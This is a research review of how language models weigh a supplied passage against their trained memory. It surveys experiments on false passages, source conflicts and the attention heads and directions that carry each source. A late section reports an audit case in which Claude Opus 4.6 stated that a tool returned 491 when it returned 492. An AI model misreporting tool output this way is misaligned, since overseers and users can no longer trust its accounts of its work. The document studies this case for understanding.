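Name substitution can leave clues to the true answer in a passage. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* tested eight models on passages with substituted names and on complete passages that ChatGPT wrote to support false answers. Models that often kept their memory-based answers after a substitution mostly gave the false answer when shown the passages ChatGPT wrote. When two of these passages contradicted a model's memory and none supported it, ChatGPT chose its memory-based answer over the false one in 3.7% of cases on PopQA, and GPT-4 did so in 8.9%.

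The new passages were more coherent, but they also included claims supporting the false answer. One states that Néma is the capital of France, cites the French government's website as proof and adds that the royal palace is there. The experiment therefore shows that models usually follow a complete, well-supported falsehood over their memory, but not how much of the effect comes from coherence alone.

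The size of the falsehood matters too. Wu and colleagues multiplied numbers in the documents by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century and altered names to three degrees, turning Bob Green into Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. Models adopted the document's answer less often the further it was from their own answer. When the errors were the same size, Claude Opus adopted false answers 30% less than GPT-4o.

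In one of their examples, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. It answered 20 mg without a document, while the correct figure in the source was 30 mg.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o rejected the absurd doses but accepted 45 mg, a wrong dose that could do real harm. A model's memory protects better against wild errors than against believable ones.

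Fouilhé and colleagues tested the effect of coherence by replacing the one-sentence falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The share of context-based answers rose in all 31 models, by between 1 and 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. The smallest gains were in GPT-2 models, which already followed the single sentence at least 88% of the time. The largest gain was in Qwen3-Base-8B, from 39% to 97%.

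A longer passage also puts more text between the false sentence and the question, so Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether unrelated text would have the same effect. They inserted 128 tokens about plant cells after the false sentence. In Pythia-2.8B, context-based answers about capitals rose from 29% to 93%, about what one might expect from a supporting passage. Moving the false sentence to just after the biology text, next to the question, lowered the figure to 41%. But the same biology text reduced context-based answers by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and 39 points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3. Outside Pythia, then, the supporting passage's effect more likely comes from its content than from the added distance.

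### When several passages disagree

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* also varied how many passages supported the model's memory and how many contradicted it. The table gives the memorisation ratio on PopQA for four of the eight models.

| Passages for and against the memory | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% | 49.5% |
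| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% | 51.7% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% | 75.7% |
| 2 for, 0 against | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 99.1% |

The researchers describe the rise from the first row to the third as confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with the model's memory. But as in Chen and colleagues' test with half the passages altered, the memory-based answer also appeared in the context, so the model could have copied it from there. A model that picked one of two opposing passages at random would score 50%, and on PopQA most of the eight models were within about 8 points of that. GPT-4 is the clearest exception. It chose the memory-based answer 65.4% of the time with one passage on each side, about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects, and half the time when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one.

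For some models, the order of the passages mattered more than their agreement with memory. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. The ratio for Google's PaLM2 rose from 38.6% to 72.2%, and GPT-4's changed by less than 2 points.

Extra documents can also weaken the influence of a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o kept 53.5% of its correct answers, up from 35.5%. Some of the added documents may have contained the right answer, so the increase doesn't necessarily come from memory.

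Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied conflicts between two supplied texts while keeping memory out of the experiment. Their questions concern fictional people, organisations and places, about which a model can have learned nothing. Each prompt contains two tables that differ in one value, such as a person's nationality, and the model must choose between the values. The measure is how much the probability of the first table's value, $A$, changes when the prompt names a source for each table:

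$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Eleven of the 13 open-weight models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, with an average shift of 30 points. Attributing a single copy of the table to two users moved the preference by only 6 points on average, so the models were responding mainly to the repeated text rather than to the number of sources. Telling the models to disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original order.

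These results cannot show whether a source's name would help a passage override a memory. Repetition does also help a passage do this, at least in older models. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice instead of once, the share of context-based answers rose to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model.

### Size, family and post-training

Larger models gave more memory-based answers in Fouilhé and colleagues' study. The table shows the average share of such answers for each kind of fact, and the Spearman correlation between that share and the number of parameters. The correlation is 1 if every larger model gives more memory-based answers than every smaller one.

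| Kind of fact | Memory-based answers | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | 58% | 0.43 |
| World capital | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book author | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company founder | 7% | 0.81 |
| All six | 24% | 0.53 |

Part of this correlation arises because larger models know more of the facts. Without a false sentence in the prompt, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of the facts and the largest 53%. Capitals and official languages are the fairest test of the effect of size, because nearly all the models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew most of them. These two kinds of fact also have the weakest correlations. Size seems to matter even when models know the facts, but less than the other rows suggest.

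The correlation also differs between model families. It averages 0.85 across the six kinds of fact in Qwen3's base models, but for company headquarters in Pythia it is −0.56, meaning larger models tended to give fewer memory-based answers. For capitals in the post-trained Qwen3 models it is only 0.14. This variation may help explain why Kortukov and colleagues found almost no difference between the small and large Llama2 models.

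Post-training is further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions or reasons at length. Fouilhé and colleagues compared each post-trained model with the base model of the same size. The table gives the average change in memory-based answers, in percentage points.

| Kind of fact | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
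| World capital | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Book author | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Official language | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| All six | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

On average, post-training made Qwen3 models rely more on the context and Ministral-3 Instruct models rely more on memory. Some individual models changed by more than these averages. For book authors, memory-based answers fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B but rose by 61.6 in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct. They also rose by 7.2 points in Qwen3-14B, against the trend in its family.

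The models in these comparisons may behave differently when people use them as assistants in a chat product. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same raw text, without the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message to a post-trained model, and cut off answers after ten tokens. This keeps the comparison with base models fair, but it stops the reasoning models from reasoning before they answer.

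### The wording of the question

Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence the same and varied the text that followed it. In one version, the next text was a question such as "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". In another, the model continued the words "Of course, the capital of Poland is". They scored each reply by whether the model assigned a higher probability to the true capital or the false one.

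Qwen3-14B favoured the true capital in 0.0% of cases after the question and 95.0% after "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The study's abstract gives the largest effect of phrasing as 80 percentage points, but the 95-point figure is from its results section, which covers all 31 models. Older models were less sensitive, with swings of 7 to 16 points in GPT-2. The swing in Pythia grew from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest.

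A plausible explanation is that the two versions resemble different kinds of text. A statement followed by "Q:" and "A:" looks like a reading exercise, in which the answer should come from the statement. "Of course" usually introduces common knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues did not test this explanation and say it is unclear which features of the wording cause the variation.

Negating the false sentence helps distinguish models that use its meaning from models that only repeat a name. When the sentence stated that the capital was *not* London, or whichever false city the prompt used, Pythia-12B's preference for that city fell from 51% of cases to 9%. The smallest Pythia model still preferred it in 97% of cases, so its apparent reliance on context was a tendency to repeat whichever city the prompt had mentioned.

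Explicit instructions also affect whether a model follows the text or its memory. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a "strict" prompt, which told it to use only the document, and a "loose" one, which told it to consider the document but use its own judgment. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often, and its confidence in its own answer had more effect on whether it did. Developers can therefore use instructions to influence which source a model follows, but not to control it fully.

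### The task

*Task Matters* tested how well models can keep to one source when the task requires it. The researchers first established each model's answer from memory, then wrote passages that agreed with it, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the planet's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party. The researchers then used the same passages in tasks that called for different sources.

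The passage and GPT-5.2's own memory each interfered with its answers when the instructions excluded them. When told to answer from memory and ignore the passage, the model scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with an agreeing one. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not the order of the conditions. Conflict between the passage and memory made little difference when the model only had to copy out the relevant sentence.

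Even when memory doesn't supply the answer, it can affect how well a model reasons about a document. *MemoReason* tests this mainly by comparing models' performance on the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with their performance on wholly fictitious versions that have the same structure. Each introduction has 12 questions and ten fictitious versions. A model that relied only on the text should do equally well on the real and fictitious versions.

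All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents. Accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, depending on the model, on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers. The largest drops were mostly on questions that needed inference rather than arithmetic or dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy, but its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. More reasoning did not close the gap. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high effort, but that increase was not statistically significant.

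Direct copying from memory explains very few of the models' errors on reasoning questions about fictitious documents. The researchers checked how often a wrong answer matched the answer for the original, real article, which would suggest that the model had recalled it instead of reasoning. Among failed reasoning questions, the share was between 1.0% and 3.2%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 2.0% of 325 failures.

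The test may understate how often models answer from memory when the names are real, because a fictitious document contains almost none of the familiar names that would prompt a model to recall the original answer. It also cannot detect recall on the original documents, because there the text and the model's memory give the same answer. The drop in accuracy shows that familiar material helps models, but it does not show how.

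*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared factual questions with questions that need several steps of reasoning. In its main tests, six models answered questions in ten languages, each with one passage that contradicted the model's memory. When the models' memory was correct and the passage was false, they kept the correct answer 13.4% of the time on factual questions from PopQA and 28.4% of the time on the reasoning questions. When their memory was wrong and the passage was correct, they gave the correct answer more than 80% of the time on both kinds of question.

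The difference between 13.4% and 28.4% may be partly due to the question format. The reasoning questions can only be answered true or false, so a model that misreads the false passage often gives the correct answer by default. On PopQA, a confused model can name someone who is neither the correct answer nor the one given in the passage. Zhao and colleagues also instructed the models to answer from the context and turned off any thinking, so these rates describe how often the models answered from memory despite being told to use the passage.

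### The language of the question and the passage

Zhao and colleagues asked models the same questions in different languages and found that a model's memory varied with the language. Without a passage, GPT-4o-mini answered 52.7% of the PopQA questions correctly in English, but 27.6% in Chinese and 26.1% in Bengali. A passage may therefore conflict with the model's memory when a question is asked in Bengali but not when it is asked in English, or the reverse.

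Language made less difference to whether a model kept an answer it knew. The average share of correct answers that models kept ranged from 10.7% in Afrikaans to 16.4% in Chinese on factual questions, and from 25.1% in Turkish to 30.7% in English on reasoning questions. Differences between models were much larger. On the reasoning questions in English, Aya-Expanse-8B kept 11.8% of its correct answers and Qwen3-80B kept 51.4%.

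Zhao and colleagues also compared how well evidence in different languages corrected a model's mistakes. Chinese, Japanese and Bengali evidence worked much better on reasoning questions than on factual ones. Swahili and Icelandic evidence worked about equally well on both, although models are trained on far less text in those languages. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to script, since most of the names in the factual questions are in Latin script, as is Swahili.

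That explanation is reasonable, but a model that accepts Chinese evidence may also fail because it cannot convert the name correctly. The paper's other explanation, that the amount of training data determines the results on the reasoning questions, is less well supported because it depends on treating Bengali as a well-resourced language, and the paper elsewhere describes Bengali as lower-resource.

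Another test gave models a true passage in one language and a false passage in another. Like Schuster and colleagues' experiment, it measures conflict between supplied texts, but memory still affected the results. Models did best when they already had the right answer in memory in both languages and worst when they had it in neither.

### Do current models have a fixed preference?

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, a Gemini model and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B. They kept only questions that all five could reliably answer without a document. They created documents supporting wrong but believable answers to specialist questions in psychology, economics and health, and also used two existing sets of conflicts between documents and models' memory.

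The models adopted the false answer most of the time on every set except FaithEval, whose passages contradict common sense. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their memory-based answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models. Only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict, and models that did so were much more likely to keep the correct answer. The psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings. Believable falsehoods thus still mislead recent models, as they did GPT-4o.

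In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a false document, the models had options besides following the document or their memory. Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high, whereas GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the claim. A count of context-based and memory-based answers would not show this difference.

Jeripity Venkata's recent test of models from the same companies had a different result. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always adopted the false statement, even when the correct fact was in their memory. Both the model versions and the tests differ, so we can't tell which accounts for the gap.

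Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the prompt, so their results on wording are more decisive. They conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model, and the evidence supports them. Whether Qwen3-14B follows its context, for example, depends on the prompt. Changing the prompt shifted one model's result by 95 points, which is more than the difference between the models in any of the comparisons above.

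In all 31 models, a coherent supporting passage made answers based on the context more common, and several studies found that models are more likely to follow the text when it conflicts with a weak memory than with a strong one. Models can also differ under the same conditions, as Claude Opus and GPT-4o did in *ClashEval*. But how often a model follows the text in one test is weak evidence of how it will behave with a different prompt, and even weaker evidence of where any single answer came from.

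## Which parts of the network carry each source?

Most studies of what happens inside the network as it produces an answer have focused on attention heads, the only parts that can carry a word from the passage to the last position. The first studies found that some heads favoured answers from the passage and others favoured answers from memory, and that changing one or two heads changed many answers. Later work found that some heads switch from one source to the other when the topic or the passage changes, so labelling a head as a "passage" or "memory" head is an uncertain guide to where an answer came from.

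### Measuring one head's contribution

A head reads the state at each position through a value matrix, mixes the results according to its attention weights, and passes the mixture through an output matrix. At the last position, this gives the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream:

$$o_h = W_O^h \sum_j a_{h,j}\, W_V^h x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the state at position $j$, and $a_{h,j}$ is the attention weight on it.

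The unembedding matrix, which converts the final state into logits, holds one vector $u_t$ for every token $t$. A token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final state, and the same product with one head's output gives that head's share. After the passage that puts Poland's capital in London, the head's contribution to the passage's answer over the remembered one is

$$\Delta_h = u_{\text{London}} \cdot o_h - u_{\text{Warsaw}} \cdot o_h$$

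If a head adds 1.5 to the logit of "London" and 0.3 to that of "Warsaw", $\Delta_h$ is 1.2. Leaving normalisation aside, the head multiplies the odds of "London" over "Warsaw" by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. A negative value would mean the head shifts the odds towards "Warsaw".

$\Delta_h$ measures only what a head writes directly into the final state, and leaves out any effect the head has on what later layers compute. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Competition of Mechanisms* that projecting onto the vocabulary can misstate a word's importance, especially in early layers. Researchers therefore usually follow the measurement with an intervention, in which they scale a head up or down and count how many answers change.

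### A memory head for capitals

Yu and colleagues applied both steps to Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads. They took 100 prompts on which the model gave the true capital and 100 on which it gave the false one, calculated every head's contribution, and looked for heads that consistently favoured the same answer. They called a head a memory head if it favoured the true capital and an in-context head if it favoured the false one. They then multiplied the candidate heads' value vectors by various factors, chose the most effective head and factor for each type, and ran the altered model on all 62,992 prompts.

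Multiplying the output of a single memory head in layer 15 by −0.7, the factor that worked best, raised context-based answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memory-based answers from 43% to 4%. The negative factor reverses the head's output, so a head that had been raising the score of "Warsaw" now lowered it. Context-based answers rose by 60 points while memory-based answers fell by 39, so about a third of the gain came from prompts that the model had previously answered with neither city.

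It was much harder to push the model towards its memory. Turning the same head up raised memory-based answers only from 43% to 50%, and turning the in-context head down also had little effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough, because the feed-forward layers store much of the factual knowledge. The in-context head was also less effective than the other head at pushing the model towards the context. Turning it up raised context-based answers by about 12 percentage points, and the model still tended to give the true capitals of frequently mentioned countries.

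The memory head's weights suggest that its job is narrower than its name implies. Multiplying a head's value and output matrices gives a matrix that determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. Yu and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split this matrix into directions, ordered by strength, and projected each onto the vocabulary. Many of the resulting words for the memory head were geographical, which was not true of the in-context head they compared it with.

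Yu and colleagues' test on other topics fits this reading. They applied the same heads and factors to CounterFact, which includes prompts such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". The model gave fewer context-based and memory-based answers, and more answers that were neither. A head that controls recall of capitals therefore can't be used to tell, in general, whether a model is using its memory.

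### Heads that lower the score of the false word

Ortu and colleagues first tested GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, and Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024, on facts from CounterFact, a dataset that covers mixed topics. Each prompt made a false statement and then repeated it without the last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They kept only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement, and drew 10,000 prompts for each model. GPT-2 ranked the false word above the true one in 96% of its prompts.

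Projecting the residual stream onto the vocabulary at every layer and position showed that, in GPT-2's early layers, the true answer was most visible at the subject ("iPhone") and the false answer at its own position ("Google"). In later layers, both were most visible at the last position. The false answer began to lead there after the fifth layer, and the attention blocks contributed more to its lead than the feed-forward blocks did.

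A few attention heads produced most of this effect. Two heads in layer 9, for example, accounted for 65% of that layer's contribution to the false word's lead. Two other heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10), supplied about 70% of everything in the network that favoured the true word. When Ortu and colleagues removed L10H7 and L11H10, the share of GPT-2's answers that were true fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

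These two heads mostly attended to "Google" rather than "iPhone". The heads that favored "Google" did too, but the first two helped "Apple" by lowering the score of "Google". Their direct contribution to "Apple" was below the average for their layers. Ortu and colleagues suggest that lowering the score of a word already in the prompt may be easier for a network to learn than raising the score of the right one.

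Attention to the passage is poor evidence that an answer came from it, because a head can attend strongly to "Google" in the passage and make "Google" less likely as the answer. The passage then affects the computation even though the answer, "Apple", is in the model's memory.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention that these heads gave to the false word by five. In GPT-2, this changed two of 33,264 attention weights and raised true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, it changed three of 270,848 and raised true answers from 30% to 50%. Yu and colleagues had found it hard to shift answers in this direction, toward the memorized answer. Ortu and colleagues attribute the difference to their wider range of topics, the form of their prompts, or their more targeted change, which affected attention to only one word. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, by Ortu, Jin and colleagues, later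 reported a similar result for models that read images, in which a small set of heads mediates conflicts between a picture and common knowledge.

### The same heads suppress true words

The attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 may lower the score of "Google" because it is false, which would mean that the network has a component that checks the context against memory. Or they may lower the score of any word that the model is about to repeat, whether or not it is true. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, replicated most of the original results and then distinguished between these two explanations.

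They replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one, so a prompt read "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads made the models worse at repeating the true statement, which should not happen if the heads suppress only falsehoods. GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when they multiplied the attention by five, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, and its other replies were mostly "the" or "also". The heads suppress copying in general, which agrees with earlier work on L10H7 that both teams cite.

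The replication also weakens the idea that strengthening these heads makes the model answer from memory. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Apple A5" contains "Apple". With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of those prompts and 23% of the rest. More than four-fifths of its true answers therefore came from prompts where it could have copied the word from the subject. When the subject's name didn't contain the answer, 45% of GPT-2's answers were neither the true word nor the false one.

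The results for Pythia-6.9B are better evidence of recall. Only 28.6% of its prompts contained the answer, probably because the larger model knew harder facts, so more of these passed the initial filter. On prompts that didn't contain the answer, strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. When the model copies the false word less readily, it can apparently answer from memory instead, but only if it can recall the fact.

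How strongly GPT-2 copied the false statement also depended on the wording. With the original wording, it gave the true answer to 412 of the 10,000 prompts. That number rose to 2,186 when only the false statement was reworded, as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", and fell to 10 when both sentences began "Many people know iPhone. It". Strengthening the heads increased true answers in every combination of wordings, though the size of the increase varied.

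### Heads that change sides

Campregher and colleagues also sorted the prompts by topic. In GPT-2, the main heads pushed in the same direction for every kind of answer, though with different strengths. In Pythia-6.9B, two heads, L18H10 and L24H5, favoured the false word for some kinds of answer and the true word for others. Their average contributions over the whole dataset were 0.00 and 0.03, so a search for heads with a large average would have missed both. Campregher and colleagues suspect that heads specialise more as models grow, but two models from different families are not enough to establish that.

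A longer passage can reverse a head's effect even when the topic stays the same. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, on questions about capitals. They removed one head at a time, first with a single false sentence in the prompt and then with a coherent paragraph supporting the falsehood. The table shows how removing each of four influential heads changed the probability of the context-based answer.

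| Head | Single false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With the single sentence, removing any of the four heads made the false answer more likely. With the paragraph, removing the last two made it less likely, so those two had been supporting the passage. Li and colleagues describe this as context heads becoming memory heads. Under the usual definition, it would be memory heads becoming context heads, since a head whose removal makes the false answer more likely must have been opposing it. Under either description, the correct label for these two heads changes with the kind of conflict.

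Li and colleagues explain the reversal with a model small enough to analyse on paper, a transformer with two layers and one head in each. It has two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject, and copying the word that followed a trigger word the last time it appeared. They proved that such a network can do both perfectly, using the same second-layer head for each. When a prompt calls for both at once, the network answers from memory if

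$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject. $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it writes out the copied word and the stored fact. The exponentials come from the softmax that produces the attention weights. Deleting the first-layer head removes the signal that identifies the word to copy, so the second-layer head recalls the fact instead. The second-layer head's role thus depends on what earlier layers have written, which would explain why a different passage can change that role.

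This dependence also makes interventions interfere with each other. With a coherent false paragraph, Gemma-2b gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Adjusting the most helpful component raised that to 0.12 and adjusting the top three raised it to 0.24, but adjusting the top ten raised it only to 0.14. To address this, Li and colleagues ran the model twice. They recorded the outputs of selected heads in the first run and added scaled copies of them in the second. They used only heads that had the desired effect in every kind of conflict.

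Across six kinds of fact, the double run raised Gemma-2b's average accuracy against coherent false paragraphs from 0.2% to 73.4%, while the same adjustment in a single run reached 52.7%. So the model still had the true answers available even when it almost never gave them. The result also shows that heads can steer a model effectively without having fixed roles. But diagnosing an answer would require knowing what a head did on that particular prompt.

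### Separate routes, with both answers still present

*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (2025) describes a cleaner division. Its method follows a named entity, such as "Warsaw", through the layers as the model processes a prompt. An ordinary probe can't follow an arbitrary entity because it detects only what it was trained to detect. The researchers marked the entity with special tokens and trained a small add-on to the network to process those markers.

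They found that knowledge from the context and knowledge from memory move between tokens through distinct sets of heads. Items compete for attention only with others of the same kind. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that some heads serve both sources, but the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues recorded how the final answer changes when a head is missing, while the other study traced which heads carry information about an entity. A head could carry only one kind of knowledge and still help an answer in one prompt and hurt it in another, depending on what later layers do with its output. Neither study tests this explanation.

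The other main finding, which matters more for tracing a single answer, is that both sources left traces across the layers when they conflicted. A detector that finds "Warsaw" inside the network therefore shows only that the fact is available to the model, which may still answer "London". When the sources agreed, their information accumulated gradually, and the amount that accumulated determined how much it influenced the output.

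### Using the heads to trace an answer

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, used attention head types to trace the sources of answers. They studied three instruction-following models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) using NQ-Swap, a set of Natural Questions passages with substituted answers.

Their measure, relevance, starts from the logit of the chosen answer and works backwards through the network, dividing the credit among the components that produced it. Unlike $\Delta_h$, it includes a head's effects through later layers. For each head they compared the average relevance in two conditions, where $R_h$ is the head's relevance for an answer:

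$$D_h = \text{mean } R_h(\text{false answer, with passage}) - \text{mean } R_h(\text{true answer, no passage})$$

The 100 highest-scoring heads became the in-context heads, and the 100 lowest-scoring became the parametric heads. Removing 20 of the relevant heads from Llama-3.1 reduced its performance by between 14% and 64%, depending on the test, while removing random heads had almost no effect. Heads chosen on NQ-Swap also mattered on TriviaQA. Removing 20 in-context heads reduced performance about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by their attention weights, which is further evidence that attention is an imperfect guide to influence.

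Removing in-context heads also hurt the model's performance when it had no passage, so these heads must do something besides reading passages. Kahardipraja and colleagues divided them by the part of the prompt they respond to. Task heads, mostly in the middle layers, respond to the question, while retrieval heads, in later layers, copy the answer. To test the retrieval heads, they inserted the title of a famous poem into a person's biography and forced the heads to attend to it. Llama-3.1 then scored 93.45% for reproducing the title, compared with 15.94% when they did the same to random heads.

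The researchers took the parametric heads' outputs from a prompt about one person and inserted them into a question about another. For example, a model asked for Mike Tyson's occupation might answer "physicist" after receiving the outputs from a prompt about Albert Einstein. This recovered the first person's details with scores of 35% to 44%, compared with 7% to 13% for random heads. The parametric heads evidently carry facts about people, but copying from the text was much easier to induce.

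The tracing tool uses the retrieval heads alone. For the first token $t$ of an answer, it projects each retrieval head's output onto the vocabulary, as in the calculation of $\Delta_h$, and a probe learns how much weight $w_h$ to give each head. Leaving normalisation aside, the score is

$$s(t) = \sum_h w_h \,(u_t \cdot o_h)$$

A high score means that the heads known for copying are producing this token, which suggests that it came from the passage. To locate its source within the passage, the tool combines the same heads' attention weights and picks the position with the highest total.

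| Model | AUROC, context or memory | Correct position found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 84% |

In one example, the prompt contained a document about the Llama language models and asked where "llama" originates. The probe classified "Meta" as coming from the document and "South America" as coming from memory. The relevance method, which works backwards from the answer, located the source word slightly more accurately, at 96% to 99%, but it takes an extra pass through the network.

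These figures come from passages with substituted answers, where the word to copy differs from the word in memory, and Kahardipraja and colleagues call their source-tracking results preliminary. The tool also depends on copying. Suppose a model reads in a passage that a woman was born in Lyon and, when asked for her country of birth, answers "France". The answer depends on the passage, but a retrieval head can't copy "France" because the word isn't there. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) addresses this by scoring heads on what they contribute to the answer's logit, and argues that methods based on attention weights miss heads that transform what they read.

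### A tool result that the model misreported

Most of these experiments used short prompts and small open models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the company's tests of the model, describes a case from a much more capable assistant. In automated audits, when a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model sometimes reported the result it expected and said it came from the tool. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model stated that the tool had returned 491.

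Anthropic's researchers computed an attribution graph, a map of how the model's features influenced one another and the output. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers have matched to a concept. The graph showed two competing routes to the output. In one, the model attended to the tool's result, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active. The route that determined the output led back to the user's message, where a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active. The model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool. Before computing the graph, the researchers had suspected an intent to deceive, because features related to deception and software bugs were active.

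The features for deception and mistakes became active on the tokens after "491". Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe internal activations in words. For the token after "491", it described an assistant trying to give a subtly wrong answer. Anthropic then had the model continue the conversation as the user, and the model produced questions such as whether the output was really 491. Anthropic concludes that the earlier calculation caused the substitution and that the model registered the discrepancy afterwards. The graph covers a single episode, so it doesn't show how often this explanation holds.

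The model calculated the answer 491 from the user's message rather than drawing on a fact stored in its parameters. The answer therefore came from the context, but from a different part than the model's response indicated. A detector that only separated context from memory could classify this answer correctly and still miss that it did not come from the tool.

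## Does a single internal direction decide which source wins?

Some attention heads push the answer toward the passage in one prompt and away from it in another, so something earlier in the network may be setting their role. The simplest possibility is a single number inside the model that is high when the answer will come from the passage and low when it will come from memory. Several teams have found something like this, and can switch a model's answer from one source to the other by changing one number, or one number per layer. It is less clear whether that number determines the source in an unedited model, or whether the same number works across topics.

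### Reading, adding and exchanging

The state of the residual stream at one position is a vector $h$ of several thousand numbers. A direction is a vector $u$ with the same number of entries, scaled to length one. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives the state's coordinate along the direction, $z = u \cdot h$. Researchers can do three things with a direction, and each supports a different conclusion.

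| Operation | What happens to the state | What a clear result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, or decoding | Nothing; the researcher computes $z$ | The state contains the information |
| Adding, or steering | $h' = h + \alpha u$ | The direction can change the answer |
| Exchanging | $h' = h + (z_{\text{other}} - z)\,u$ | Differences that the model itself produces along the direction affect the answer |

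Suppose the state has only two numbers, $h = (5, 0)$, and the direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The state's coordinate along $u$ is 3. If a matched prompt has a coordinate of 8, the exchange adds 5 times $u$ and gives $(8, 4)$, whose coordinate is 8. The part of the state at right angles to $u$ does not change.

A reading can predict an answer without affecting it. Steering does affect the answer, but the researcher chooses $\alpha$ and can push the coordinate to values the model never reaches on its own. An exchange uses only values the model has produced, so it comes closest to testing what the unedited model does.

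### A direction trained to switch the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, made the strongest claim for a single direction. They gave a model a false passage, a question and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to answer only from it. If the passage is "The capital of France is London", the right answer is "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so any difference inside the model comes from the instruction.

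Pair accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly under both instructions. A model that always repeats the passage gets half the prompts right but has a pair accuracy of zero. After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B reached a pair accuracy of 85–95%.

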